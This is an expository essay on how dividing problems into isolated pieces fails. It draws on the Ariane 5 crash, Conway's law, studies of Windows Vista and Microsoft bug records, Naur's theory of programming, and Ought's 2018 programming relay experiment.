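The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. Engineers had reused its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement, from the smaller Ariane 4. One routine in the software was useful only before liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds afterward because this had helped Ariane 4 handle late pauses in the countdown. The routine converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767.

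On Ariane 4, the value could not exceed the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit and the unit shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

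The decisions behind this had been reasonable for Ariane 4. The inquiry board's 1996 report found that seven conversions in the software could have overflowed. The designers protected four and left three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, because their analysis showed that those values would stay within range. Easterbrook (2005) explains in a lecture on the accident that they also assumed any fault would be a random hardware error, which made it sensible to shut down and switch to the backup. The Ariane 5 engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

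Running the unit's software on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory would have exposed the problem, as it did when investigators tried it after the accident. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so its supplier had no reason to test for it. Engineers simulated the complete flight, but with a model of the unit in place of the real one. They believed that earlier tests had qualified the real unit and that it would be difficult to feed it accurate enough simulated signals. Reviewers might have questioned the three unprotected conversions, but the reasons for leaving them unprotected were buried in the documentation instead of appearing beside the code.

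The backup was useless because it shared the assumption that had failed. Separately written programs can also share a faulty assumption. Prokop, a NASA engineer, cites an experiment in which Brilliant and colleagues had several programs written from one specification. Two or more programs failed on the same case far more often than if their failures had been independent. Cross-checking answers in a question tree may likewise do little good if all the workers received the same incomplete question.

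### Three kinds of mismatch

The orbiter's interface specified the right unit, newton-seconds, but one side *violated* that term. On Ariane 5, the range of safe values was an *unwritten* term. The Ariane 4 designers knew the range and other people knew the new trajectory, but the specification didn't connect the two. The conflict over Aesop's main loop involved an *unrecognized* term, because the packages' designers hadn't known they needed to specify which package was in control.

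The wording of a subquestion is also an interface, and it can fail in all three ways. Suppose the worker pricing the buses for the museum trip is asked "What does a 50-seat bus with a driver cost for a day?" and answers "$420." With two buses, the total is again $1,380, $120 under the budget.

- **Violated:** The worker copied the price of a bus without a driver, and a driver costs $90 more. The trip really costs $1,560. The question was clear, and anyone who compared the answer with the question and the price list could find the mistake.
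- **Unwritten:** The asker knows that the children will return at 7 p.m., and the worker can see on the price list that each bus costs $75 extra after 5 p.m. The trip costs $1,530. The tree contains both facts, but no one person has them both, and rereading the question and the answer separately reveals no error.
- **Unrecognized:** The city admits only low-emission buses to the street outside the museum, and these cost $500 each. The trip costs $1,540. Neither the asker nor the worker has ever heard of such a rule, so it doesn't occur to either of them to mention the type of engine.

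Checking each answer against its question finds only violated terms. To find an unwritten term, the asker and the worker have to compare what they know, as developers do in a walk-through. An unrecognized term may be discovered only by checking something outside the tree, such as by calling the museum or sending one bus on a trial run. Formal proof has the same limitation, since researchers have found bugs in formally verified systems whose proofs relied on false assumptions about the systems' surroundings.

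It is hard to say how common unrecognized terms are, because fault reports rarely record what everyone on a project knew. In a bulletin on 55 major aerospace software failures, NASA (2023) attributed 40 percent of the errors to absent code, a category that includes missing requirements and situations nobody had anticipated. Somebody may have known about some of the missing requirements. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers keep discovering requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after the systems are in use, so even a good process cannot produce a complete list at the start.

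## Do systems end up copying the structure of the organizations that build them?

Two groups can agree on an interface only if they communicate, and who communicates with whom usually depends on how a manager has divided the work. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations therefore produce designs that copy their own structure, a claim known as Conway's law. Researchers call this correspondence *mirroring*. Conway's law matters for factored problem solving because a question tree is a rigid organization whose structure someone has to choose before anyone knows the answer.

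### Conway's argument

Conway's article "How Do Committees Invent?", reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, compares two networks. One links the parts of a system wherever two parts work together, and the other links the groups that designed those parts wherever two groups communicate.

1. For every part of the system, some group designed it.
2. If two parts work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface. Either one group designed both parts or two groups communicated.
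3. If two parts have no link, their designers had nothing to negotiate.

If each part has its own group, the two networks are identical. If one group designs several parts, the organization's network is a simplified copy of the system's, with those parts merged into a single point.

In Conway's best-known example, a research organization had eight people to write two compilers, programs that translate a programming language into instructions a machine can run. Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three. The match suggests that the teams' structure shaped the compilers, but the organization had assigned people after estimating how hard each job was, and a harder job might have needed more phases whoever did it.

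Conway later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* rejected his article because it had not proved its thesis. He concedes in a footnote that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. His argument also covers only the links that designers provided for. The trajectory of Ariane 5 affected its reused guidance unit even though nobody had connected the two in a specification. An organization chart may therefore help predict which interfaces people will design, but it can't reveal every dependency.

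Conway also argued, independently of the proof, that people have to divide the work before they understand the problem well. That division rules out some designs because the people who would have to work them out together have no reason to talk, and every further delegation rules out more. Conway wrote that no design group can be "both organized and unbiased." Since the first design is almost never the best one, an organization needs to be able to change its structure, but people find it painful and expensive to abandon what they have made.

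None of this implies that mirroring is good or bad. In *The mirroring hypothesis*, Colfer and Baldwin (2016) separate the claim that mirroring happens from the claim that mirrored organizations perform better. They also point out that the influence can run in either direction. Conway thought that the organization shapes the design. The organization theorist James Thompson argued in 1967 that managers should group people whose tasks depend on each other, which would mean that the work shapes the organization.

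### Do different organizations build different programs?

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested the descriptive claim in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* by comparing programs that did the same job but came from different kinds of organization. One program in each pair came from an open-source project, usually with dozens or hundreds of contributors in many countries, and the other came from a small, close-knit team. If Conway was right, the scattered contributors should have produced more modular programs, because they had fewer chances to coordinate.

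MacCormack and colleagues recorded which source files call functions in which other files, then followed the chains of calls. If file A calls B and B calls C, a change to C may affect A. They defined a program's *propagation cost* as the average percentage of its files that a change to one file could affect, including the changed file.

Suppose a program has four files, and A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D. A change to D could affect all four files, a change to C three, a change to B two, and a change to A only A. On average, a change could affect 2.5 of the four files, so the propagation cost is 62.5 percent. If A instead calls B, C and D directly, the propagation cost falls to about 44 percent, although the program still contains three calls.

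| Type of program | Open-source project | Close-knit team |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux (1st version), 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system | Linux (2nd version), 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

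The open-source program had a lower propagation cost in every pair, by a factor of two to six. (The abstract gives a maximum of eight, but no pair in the results reaches that.) As in the example with four files, the pattern of direct calls mattered more than their number, since calls were clearly denser in the close-knit team's program in only three of the pairs.

Gnumeric had by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source programs, and its organization was unusually concentrated. Its top contributor made almost 40 percent of the changes, and its top four made about 70 percent. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost was below 1 percent, the top four made less than a quarter of the changes. This fits Conway's law, but spreadsheets may also just need more connections, since StarCalc, another spreadsheet, had the highest propagation cost among the other teams' programs.

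The comparison can't show what caused the differences. Limited communication may have kept the contributors from connecting distant parts of the code. Or the founders of open-source projects may have chosen modular designs so that strangers could contribute, or volunteers may have joined only the projects that were already modular. Many open-source projects also started later than their counterparts, so their developers could learn from earlier products. The study found only that loosely connected organizations tend to write loosely connected programs. It didn't test whether particular parts of a program correspond to particular groups of people.

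### Where mirroring breaks down

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of products that included software, cars, aircraft and buildings. Of these, 68 asked whether mirroring occurred.

| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within a firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
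| Alliances of firms | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All studies of firms** | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| **Open collaborative projects** | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

Mirroring is thus common in firms, but most studies of open projects did not find it. This is compatible with the matched pairs, which Baldwin also worked on. An open-source program can have few internal connections even though its developers don't stay within its modules. In four of the ten unmirrored cases, core developers worked on many modules, and in five, temporary groups collaborated closely for short periods. (The tenth study was flawed.)

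Colfer and Baldwin explain these exceptions with *actionable transparency*, which means that everyone involved in a piece of work can see its current state, understand it and change it. A developer who wants to know how someone else's module behaves can read its code, alter it, run the program and undo the change if something breaks. The two developers may never need to talk, because each can learn what the other has done from the program. In some programming contests, even rivals could copy and modify each other's entries, and the winning program contained the work of dozens of people.

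This works best for small contributions to parts that are easy to understand, and less well when one person's best choice depends on what someone else is about to decide. Core developers still communicate often when working on the most interconnected parts of a program.

The evidence on whether mirroring *helps* is more mixed. Among 64 studies of performance in firms, 21 found mirrored organizations that did well and ten found unmirrored ones that did badly. But 13 found unmirrored organizations that did well, and six found mirrored ones that did badly. (Some studies count more than once.)

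The ten unmirrored failures had a common cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularization. Managers divided a product into modules before they knew how its parts affected each other. Chrysler, for instance, gave a supplier a written specification for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the companies had to start again. The second attempt succeeded after their engineers began meeting in person and phoning each other every day.

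Mirroring can also trap an organization in an old design. Established makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, had organized themselves around the components of their existing machines. When rivals found better ways to link the components, these companies struggled to see the advantage.

One remedy is *partial mirroring*, in which people keep separate tasks but learn about more than their own. An aircraft manufacturer may buy its engines from a supplier but still employ engineers who understand them. All 20 studies of partial mirroring found that it worked well. Colfer and Baldwin note that these results probably make it look better than it is, because researchers tend to study successful firms.

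### Organization and failures in Windows Vista

Two studies of Microsoft's operating system Windows Vista tested whether the organization of the work is linked to the quality of the product. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, examined 3,404 binaries, the files of machine code that make up the system. Together they represented more than 50 million lines of source code. The study used eight measures to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release:

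- the number of current employees who had edited the binary's code
- the number of former employees who had edited it
- the total number of edits
- how far down the organization chart a single manager's staff accounted for at least 75 percent of the edits
- the size of that manager's group as a share of the larger organization it belonged to
- the share of edits that came from the organization that owned the binary
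- the share of the binary's engineers who worked under that manager
- the number of organizations that each made more than 10 percent of the edits

They then compared the predictions with those from five sets of more conventional measures. *Precision* is the percentage of flagged binaries that really were failure-prone, and *recall* is the percentage of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

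| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organizational measures had the highest precision and recall. Nagappan and colleagues repeatedly built the model on a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, with similar results. O'Reilly's *Making Software* also reports a model based on social networks, with 76.9 percent precision and 70.5 percent recall, but cautions that all these results come from Microsoft and may not hold elsewhere.

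Some of the eight measures only weakly reflect organizational structure. The number of edits also appears in the churn model, which came closest overall, and the number of engineers partly reflects how much work a binary needed. The published comparison also tests each set of measures separately, so it doesn't show how much the organization chart would improve predictions that already account for a binary's complexity and how often it changed.

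*Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird et al., 2009) examined whether distance between developers harmed the quality of Windows Vista, which was built in 59 buildings on three continents. It classified each binary by the smallest area, from a single building to the whole world, whose developers made at least 75 percent of its changes. In the main comparison, binaries developed across distant sites had 9.2 percent more failures than those developed close together, but the difference became negligible after accounting for the number of developers. Location alone explained only 2 to 4 percent of the variation in failures, and adding the number of developers raised this to 33 percent.

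Managers might have given distant teams the easier binaries, which would have hidden any harm from distance. To check, Bird and colleagues compared the two groups of binaries on size, complexity, dependencies, test coverage and other features, and found almost no difference. Similarly, *Who? What? Where?* (2012) found that widely distributed components of the open-source Firefox web browser had no more defects than others.

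At Microsoft, engineers on different continents often had the same direct manager, used the same tools and worked to the same release date. Experienced staff had moved from headquarters in Redmond to the Hyderabad site, and one engineer typically made about half the changes to a binary. Bird and colleagues concluded that a project does better when one compact organization runs it across the world than when several organizations share it in one place.

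Neither study establishes a cause. A difficult binary may need engineers from many departments and also fail more often, in which case moving it to a single department might not help. In the second study, controlling for team size would hide part of the harm done by distance if splitting work between sites brings in more people, as Herbsleb and Mockus found at Lucent. But even without that control, the difference was small. A stronger test would follow similar binaries before and after a reorganization that had nothing to do with their difficulty.

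### Do the people who need to talk actually talk?

An organization chart shows only roughly who communicates. Cataldo, Wagstrom and Herbsleb measured the fit between dependencies and communication more directly in one software project. They used the files each developer changed, and the dependencies between those files, to work out who needed to coordinate. They compared this with who actually had contact, for example in online chats or by working at the same site.

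A team's *congruence* is the share of needed links that exist. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each work on a file that depends on the other two, so all three pairs need to coordinate. If Ana talks to Ben and Ben talks to Carla, but Ana and Carla have no contact, congruence is two-thirds. Cataldo and colleagues found that developers finished work sooner when congruence was higher. The most productive developers in particular changed how they used electronic communication over time and reached higher congruence. But good developers may be better at finding the right people, so communication may not be the reason they work faster.

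Who needs to talk to whom also changes as a project goes on. Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, criticize the usual theory of modular design for treating coordination as static. A team whose communication fits the design at first can lose that fit when a new feature connects two previously unrelated modules. MacCormack and colleagues describe a study by Sosa and colleagues of a jet engine project, in which engineers mostly talked to those whose parts connected with theirs. Engineers with connected parts were more likely not to talk when the connection crossed an organizational boundary.

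How closely an organization should mirror its product may depend on how complex the product is. *Grounding the "mirroring hypothesis"* (Querbes and Frenken, 2018) explored this with an NK model, in which a product has N components and the value of each depends on K others. Suppose a product has 20 components, each with two possible versions. If K is zero, designers can choose the better version of each component separately, which takes 40 evaluations. If every component affects every other, they may have to compare all 1,048,576 combinations to be sure of finding the best.

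In Querbes and Frenken's model, organizations that perfectly mirrored the product did well only when the product had many components and low complexity. Imperfect mirroring did better for products with few components and high complexity. This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how common each kind of product is, but it is consistent with the review's finding that firms benefit from knowledge that crosses boundaries when they don't yet understand a product well.

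### What the first split of a question decides

A question tree closely resembles what Conway called a military-style organization, in which everyone has one superior and a limited number of subordinates. Conway argued that the more such an organization restricts communication to the chain of command, the more its designs resemble its organization chart, and a question tree allows no other communication. Conway also counted explanations as systems. An account of a plane crash, for example, combines accounts of the flight path, the radio messages and the damage, each with its own supporting evidence. A question tree's answer has the same form, and its structure copies the tree's.

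Suppose the school from the earlier example can visit the museum on Wednesday or Friday. Tickets cost $6 per child on Wednesday and $8 on Friday. The bus company charges $420 per bus on either day, but it has only one bus available on Wednesday. A second bus from another company would cost $580.

The original tree divides the cost into tickets and buses. If each worker reports the lowest price available, the ticket worker answers $540, the Wednesday price, and the bus worker answers $840, the Friday price. The asker adds them and gets $1,380, but neither day offers both prices. The real cost is $1,540 on Wednesday or $1,560 on Friday, both over the $1,500 budget. The choice of day affects both branches, but nobody is responsible for it.

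The asker could instead ask one worker "What would the trip cost on Wednesday?" and another the same question about Friday. Each branch then has a fixed day, and the answers, $1,540 and $1,560, are correct. But the school could also send half the group each day. It would then need only one $420 bus per day, and the total would be $1,470, which is within the budget. Neither worker can suggest this, because each knows about only one day. The asker might think of it, but not from the two totals alone.

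The first split matters most because the information it separates can be combined only at the top, after passing through the most summaries. Every split causes this problem for some issues. Dividing by cost separated facts about the same day, while dividing by day ruled out a plan that used both days.

In one way, a bad split is easier to correct in a question tree than in a company, because the asker can throw away a set of questions and write new ones without reorganizing any departments. Iterated amplification allows this after every answer, until the asker runs out of questions. The harder part is noticing that the split is wrong, and there are several ways to make that more likely.

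- **Conditional answers.** The bus worker could answer "$840 on Friday or $1,000 on Wednesday." This worker needn't know anything about tickets, only that the price depends on something the question left out. The asker would then see that the day matters and could write questions that specify it.
- **Two different splits.** One set of workers could divide the cost by type and another by day. The first would report $1,380 and the second at least $1,540, so the asker would know that something was wrong. This takes more work, and it fails if both sets of questions leave out the same fact.
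- **A worker with a wider view.** As in partial mirroring, someone could read parts of both branches and look for assumptions that conflict. That worker needs more time and context than the others, and in a large tree could read only a small part of the whole.

Actionable transparency would go further by letting every worker read and change any branch. They would then no longer be solving self-contained pieces. They would also need a way to tell whether a change had made the answer better or worse, as programmers can by running the program.

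## What is lost when nobody understands the whole system?

Partial mirroring works because some people know about more than their own part of a product. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed experienced developers, architects and managers. They argue that understanding a system differs from understanding its code. Someone who understands a system knows its main parts, what they are for and how they work together, even if they have never read most of the code. In many large projects, few people have even this general knowledge of the system.

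### The few people who knew the application

*A field study of the software design process for large systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988) draws on interviews with staff from 17 large projects at nine companies. According to Ralph Johnson's wiki page *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, most of the systems were military, and they usually took hundreds of people five years or more. Three problems recurred across the projects.

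Curtis and colleagues called the first problem the thin spread of application knowledge, meaning knowledge of the activity the software supports, such as how pilots fly or how a telephone company bills its customers. Most projects had plenty of people who could program but few who had this knowledge. As one participant put it, "writing code isn't the problem, understanding the problem is the problem." Second, requirements changed during the projects and conflicted with each other. Third, communication broke down or got stuck. For example, designers needed descriptions of how people would use the system, but customers seldom passed them on.

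The three problems can make each other worse. When a requirement changes, someone has to work out what else the change affects. Programmers who don't know the application have to ask one of the few people who do, and those few become a bottleneck.

On many projects, one or two people, usually senior systems engineers, took the main responsibility for the design. On about a third of the projects, one of these people had remarkable control over the outcome, and colleagues sometimes said they had "saved" the system. These designers stood out because they knew much more about the application than their colleagues did. One person quoted in the study said of such knowledge that somebody had to "spend a hundred million dollars to get that knowledge in my head."

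The study suggests that few people understood the whole system, and that projects relied heavily on those who did. But interviews can't establish that these designers caused their projects to succeed, because people often credit a success to one person afterward. A designer could also control a project without understanding all of it.

### Conceptual integrity

Brooks wanted projects to deliberately leave design to a few people. He thought the most important quality of a design was *conceptual integrity*, which means that all of a system's features follow the same set of ideas. Suppose three teams each add a "delete" command to a word processor. Deleted text goes to a wastebasket, deleted tables disappear at once, and deleted pictures disappear after a warning. Each team can defend its choice, but users have to learn three rules and will sometimes lose a table. Brooks preferred to leave out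 even a good feature if it didn't fit the rest of the system.

Brooks recommended that a small group of architects decide everything the user sees, and that a larger group of implementers decide how to make it work. He learned this from a mistake on OS/360. Ten architects said they needed ten months to write the specifications, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of the 150 implementers who would build the control program offered to have them write the specifications on time, and Brooks accepted, partly because they would otherwise have had nothing to do. The implementers still finished three months late, and Brooks estimated that the system's lack of conceptual integrity then added a year to debugging. His figure is one manager's estimate of what would have happened otherwise, but he was criticizing his own decision.

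The person at the top of a question tree could act as the architect and set a rule such as "anything deleted can be restored." The rule helps only if every asker repeats it in every question where it matters. Unlike the three teams, the workers can't infer it from each other's work.

### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that passing on such rules would never be enough. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build up, and that the code and documents are secondary. Naur called this understanding a *theory*, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of an activity can do it well, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

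According to Naur, a programmer with the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond what the documents contain:

- explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world the program ignores
- explain why each part of the program is the way it is
- respond to a request for a change by seeing how it resembles something the program already does

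Naur's main example was a compiler that group A had written for one programming language and group B wanted to adapt to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation, written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. Yet several of group B's important proposals for adding the new features made no use of facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. Group B instead planned patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

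Group B therefore avoided the damage and produced the compiler it wanted. The compiler declined later, when other programmers in group B's organization took it over without help from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but many unrelated additions had made it useless.

In a second example, a company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories and adapted it for each customer. The company's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on the system since its design. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. The customers' programmers had documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the company's programmers could easily solve.

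Better documents would not have solved this, Naur argued, for the following reason.

1. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
2. Nobody can reduce such resemblances to a list of criteria, just as nobody can do so for faces, tunes or the taste of wine.
3. So no document can contain everything that a programmer with the theory knows.

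Naur compared this to physics. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a student must know that force equals mass times acceleration, and must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets and recognize other situations like them.

A program therefore "dies," in Naur's terms, when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if people go on using it. New programmers can learn the theory only by working closely with people who already have it. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a theory from documents alone, though he allowed that a new team might build a different one with great effort. He thought the team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

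### Was the knowledge merely unwritten?

Group A's quick answers also suggest a less pessimistic explanation, that much of the theory could have been written down but wasn't. The group's members could say what was wrong with each proposal and what to do instead, so they could have recorded such advice beforehand, perhaps as a list of typical extensions and the right way to make each one.

Naur's third step is also open to question, because a text can teach people to recognize a resemblance without defining it. Physics textbooks do this with worked examples and exercises, and students learn to handle new cases without contact with the people who developed the theory. Computers have learned to recognize faces from large collections of photographs, using criteria that nobody could have written down. So a record may contain enough to learn from even if no one can state the rule.

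Naur's best evidence against this reply is that group B's documentation described the relevant facilities, but the group failed to see that they applied. Longer documentation might only have given the group more to overlook. But Naur tells the story from memory or from a participant's account, and it is unclear how carefully group B had read the documents.

Sometimes the missing knowledge would have fit in a sentence. *A Theory of Shared Understanding for Software Organizations* (Aranda, 2010) describes Judith Segal's study of a project to write software for research instruments in space. The scientists and programmers communicated almost entirely through a requirements document and a specification. The finished software lacked some useful features. One participant explained that the research organization had assumed the features would be there, while "we were sort of assuming they knew they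 weren't." The scientists had access to the specification, but their project manager said a list of 400 items in such dry language was very hard to read.

### What the bug records left out

Microsoft's bug records provide a more systematic test of what people know but don't write down. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, chose ten bugs that Microsoft had recently dealt with, nine at random and one because it had come from a customer. They followed each bug back through the database, emails and documents, and interviewed 26 people. For every bug they compiled four histories, each using more evidence than the last. Added together, the ten bugs give these totals:

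| Evidence used | Events found | People found |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic search of the bug record | 103 | 67 |
| Automatic search of emails and other electronic records as well | 315 | 121 |
| Careful reading of all these records by a person | 519 | 163 |
| Interviews as well | 617 | 175 |

Three complicated bugs account for about four-fifths of the events, so the totals are a poor guide to a typical bug. But the bug record was incomplete in all ten cases and wrong or misleading in seven. Aranda and Venolia lacked important details in nine cases, even after gathering every electronic trace they could find.

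Some of the gaps were simple omissions, such as the cause of a bug or a link to the code that fixed it. Others left a misleading account of what had happened. One developer seemed to have written hundreds of lines of code extraordinarily soon after someone found a bug, but had copied them from a previous employer, which Microsoft had bought. Another developer fixed a bug without knowing that a tester had already reported it. In two cases, someone made the correct diagnosis early on, but the others ignored it during a rapid exchange of emails.

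The reasons for people's decisions were the hardest to recover from the records. Nobody could tell from the database why a tester had reported a failure she thought was probably a false alarm, or why activity on an urgent bug had stopped for weeks. Interviews often supplied the answers, which could explain the whole course of events.

Aranda and Venolia also asked 1,500 Microsoft employees about the last bug they had helped to resolve. The bug's record described the repair incompletely, inaccurately or not at all in 35 percent of cases, and the cause in 26 percent. The bug's official owner was driving the work in only 34 percent of cases. These figures are rough because only 110 people replied.

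The study supports the view that much knowledge is merely unwritten, since people could usually explain their decisions when asked. But it is weaker evidence against Naur than it seems, because people can often explain a past decision without being able to teach a stranger to make the next one. The interviews also began soon after the bugs were closed, before people had forgotten.

### Putting the parts back together

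Knowledge of the whole also goes out of date as people change the parts. Grinter (1998), in *Recomposition*, studied what developers do to keep it current. The title is her term for all the work of coordinating the assembly of a product from its parts. Developers do this many times before a release because they need a working version to test their changes.

Grinter studied three companies: a toolmaker with fewer than 20 developers, a computer manufacturer with 700 and a large office-software company. At each, developers had to discover dependencies that the original division of work did not reveal. Some were easy to see, such as when the computer had to process one module before another. The hardest to find appeared only while the program was running. One module might rely on something another module happened to do, with hardly any trace in the code.

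Developers also depended on past decisions. Before changing a module, they often looked at earlier versions to find out why a colleague had written it that way and what problems the colleague had already considered. In many cases that colleague had left. Tracing the history took so long that some developers didn't try. One admitted that under time pressure, "I'll just kind of blast ahead and cross my fingers."

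Each team had a build manager who regularly combined the team's modules into a working version. The build manager had to know which changes were under way, in what order to process the modules, and how the modules depended on each other when running. This meant staying in touch with nearly everyone on the team. The 700-person company could not rely on such contacts alone. Some developers there didn't know who was using their code, so they sent out general announcements and hoped the users would reply. If a module's owner left, the connection could disappear. The company set up one department to manage widely shared code and another to assemble and test the whole product.

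The companies were all successful, and most of the interviews took place at the smallest, so the study can't show how often recomposition fails. Grinter (2003) argued in a later article, also titled "Recomposition," that software tools reduce some of this work but do not scale to the rest.

A build manager could talk to the developers while they were working and run the assembled program to see whether it broke. An asker in a question tree also has to put the parts back together, but sees only the answers to the subquestions.

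### Three kinds of lost context

A group can sometimes solve a problem even if nobody in it understands the whole. Aranda describes Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on a ship entering a harbor. A lookout measures the direction of a landmark and reports the number, a second person collects the numbers, and a third plots them on a chart. Nobody on the team fully understands the situation, yet together they work out where the ship is. This is factored problem solving, and it works because earlier generations understood the whole problem and built the solution into the charts, the instruments and the procedure. People dividing up a new problem don't have that advantage, and they can lose three things.

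*Unshared knowledge* is something one person knows and could easily say, but that never reaches the person who needs it. Examples include the wheelchair on the museum trip, the missing features of the space software, and the reasons behind many of Microsoft's bug fixes. *Managing Design Knowledge to Provide Assistance to Large-Scale Software Development* (1992) calls this knowledge "folklore" and describes it as a critical problem for large projects.

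*Tacit knowledge* is hard to put into words. A teacher who has taken many classes to museums may look at a timetable and see at once that it won't work. The teacher can suggest a better one, but can't write a rule that would let a stranger spot the next bad timetable. Group A's ability to recognize a harmful patch may have been partly tacit.

A *global property* belongs to the whole system and not to any one part, so no single worker could have reported it. Suppose a web page uses ten services, each built by a separate team that must keep its response time within 100 milliseconds. If the page calls the services one after another, it can take a second to load. If users will wait only 300 milliseconds, the product can fail even though all ten teams met their specifications.

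To set sensible time limits for the services, somebody has to know how often the page calls each one and in what order. Dividing the 300 milliseconds equally, with 30 for each service, would rule out some good designs. Nine services that take 10 milliseconds each and one that takes 150 add up to only 240, although the slow one uses five times its share. The page can also be too slow even if every service stays within its limit. If it lists 50 products and calls a 20-millisecond service separately for each, those calls alone take a second.

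Security is often harder to calculate than response time, which can be added up once somebody knows what to include. One part of an online store might show the last four digits of a customer's credit card to anyone who phones with the customer's name and address. Another part might accept those four digits as proof of identity for a password reset. Each team could reasonably consider its own rule harmless, but together the two rules let a stranger take over the account.

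### What better notes or a longer context would restore

Better notes would restore much of the unshared knowledge, but they take time to write and are useful only if people read them. Aranda reports that Lethbridge and colleagues found that most software documentation was out of date, untrustworthy and seldom consulted, although developers welcomed descriptions of a system's overall architecture. Short notes on the main parts and the reasons for important decisions would therefore probably help more than a complete record.

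A longer context, which lets an AI model take in more text at once, would help with knowledge that is written down where others don't look. In the Microsoft study, careful reading of all the electronic records turned up 519 events, five times as many as an automatic search of the bug records alone. A model that could read all the records might find as many, but it would miss unrecorded conversations. It might also need to ask questions, because people writing notes can't foresee everything a reader will want to know. Workers in a simple question tree can't ask the person above them anything, and the programmers in Ought's 41-person relay chain couldn't ask their predecessors anything.

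Tacit knowledge is a harder case. A long context could hold hundreds of past changes, along with the reviewers' reasons for accepting or rejecting them, and a reader might learn from these what no one could state as a rule. But having a lot of material isn't always enough, as Naur's group B found. Its most effective help came from group A, whose members already had the theory and could judge a proposal at a glance. This is encouraging for oversight in one respect, since group A could catch the new compiler's worst mistakes without having to write it. However, group A needed to understand the whole design, and the overseer of a more capable system may lack that understanding.

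If a web page calls ten services, the details of any one service aren't enough to work out how long the page takes to load. A longer context would help if it let one reader see all ten services and the order of the calls. The reader could then add up the times, although the result would still depend on the network and the number of users. Loading the page and timing it is more reliable, and doesn't require understanding the services.

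## What happened when people had to solve problems in isolated pieces?

Programmers on ordinary projects can ask a colleague a question, read each other's code or run the whole program. In factored problem solving, workers can't do most of these things, and a few experiments have tested how well people manage without them. In one, programmers who worked in relay solved four of 40 puzzles. In another, a crowd of seven developers who each saw one function at a time produced more than five times as much as one developer working alone.

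### Ought's programming relay

Ought ran its relay experiment from September to November 2018. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the iterated amplification paper, had suggested it as a game. A team would receive a hard programming problem, and each player would work on it for ten minutes before emailing it to the next player, who had never seen it. He imagined that the first player might think of three approaches and leave a list of tasks, which were to investigate each approach, summarize how promising it looked, then read the summaries and pursue the best one. He expected turn length to matter a great deal. Ten-second turns seemed impossible, and two-week turns seemed much easier than ten-minute ones.

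Ought took its problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both a mathematical idea and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a team had succeeded. The first player received only the puzzle. Each player could write notes in a shared document and edit a shared program before passing both to the next player.

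In total, 103 volunteer programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles. Only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five players, and the players solved four. Ought estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Even at 90 minutes each, one player would solve 32 puzzles in 48 hours.

This comparison probably makes the relay look worse than it was. Ought (2018) noted that some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either. Most chains were also short, and the average puzzle received only 72 minutes of work. Some failures were narrow. After 13 turns on "A Scoop of Blancmange," players reached an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which did not count as a solution. On "Prize Strings," players built on each other's work and had the right answer after three turns.

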